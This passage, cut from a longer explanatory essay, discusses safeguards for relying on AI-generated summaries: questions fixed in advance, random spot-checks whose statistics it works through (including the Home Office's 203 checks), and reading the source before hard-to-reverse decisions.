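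There is better evidence for fixing questions in advance. Favourable wording in cancer trial abstracts seems to mislead models much less when they answer a specific question than when they rate how promising a treatment is. Ko and colleagues also found that a running checklist of unverified conditions helped one of the search agents they tested, though it barely helped another. The engineer could ask for every restriction on the bridge's use, every defect rated serious and every part the inspectors couldn't reach. It makes sense to write these questions before reading the summary, because *First Impressions* suggests that whatever people read first shapes their judgement. Even a good list won't uncover a problem nobody thought to ask about.

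Checking random summaries against the source is the only one of these safeguards that can show how often the summaries fail. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of summaries checked, and hardly at all on the share checked. If the Home Office's 203 checks were a random sample, they would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within about five percentage points, even though they covered perhaps 0.3% of cases. If 15% of summaries are faulty, even one reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty summary.

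The same checks give almost no protection to an individual claimant or a single bridge. An engineer who compares six random pages of the 60-page report with the summary has a 10% chance of picking page 41. An organisation can use random checks to decide whether to trust a tool, but it needs a further safeguard for each case, such as requiring someone to read the source before a decision that would be hard to reverse. Reviewers also need to be able to fail a summary for what it leaves out. The Home Office already collects scores for omissions, so it could make this change without new data.
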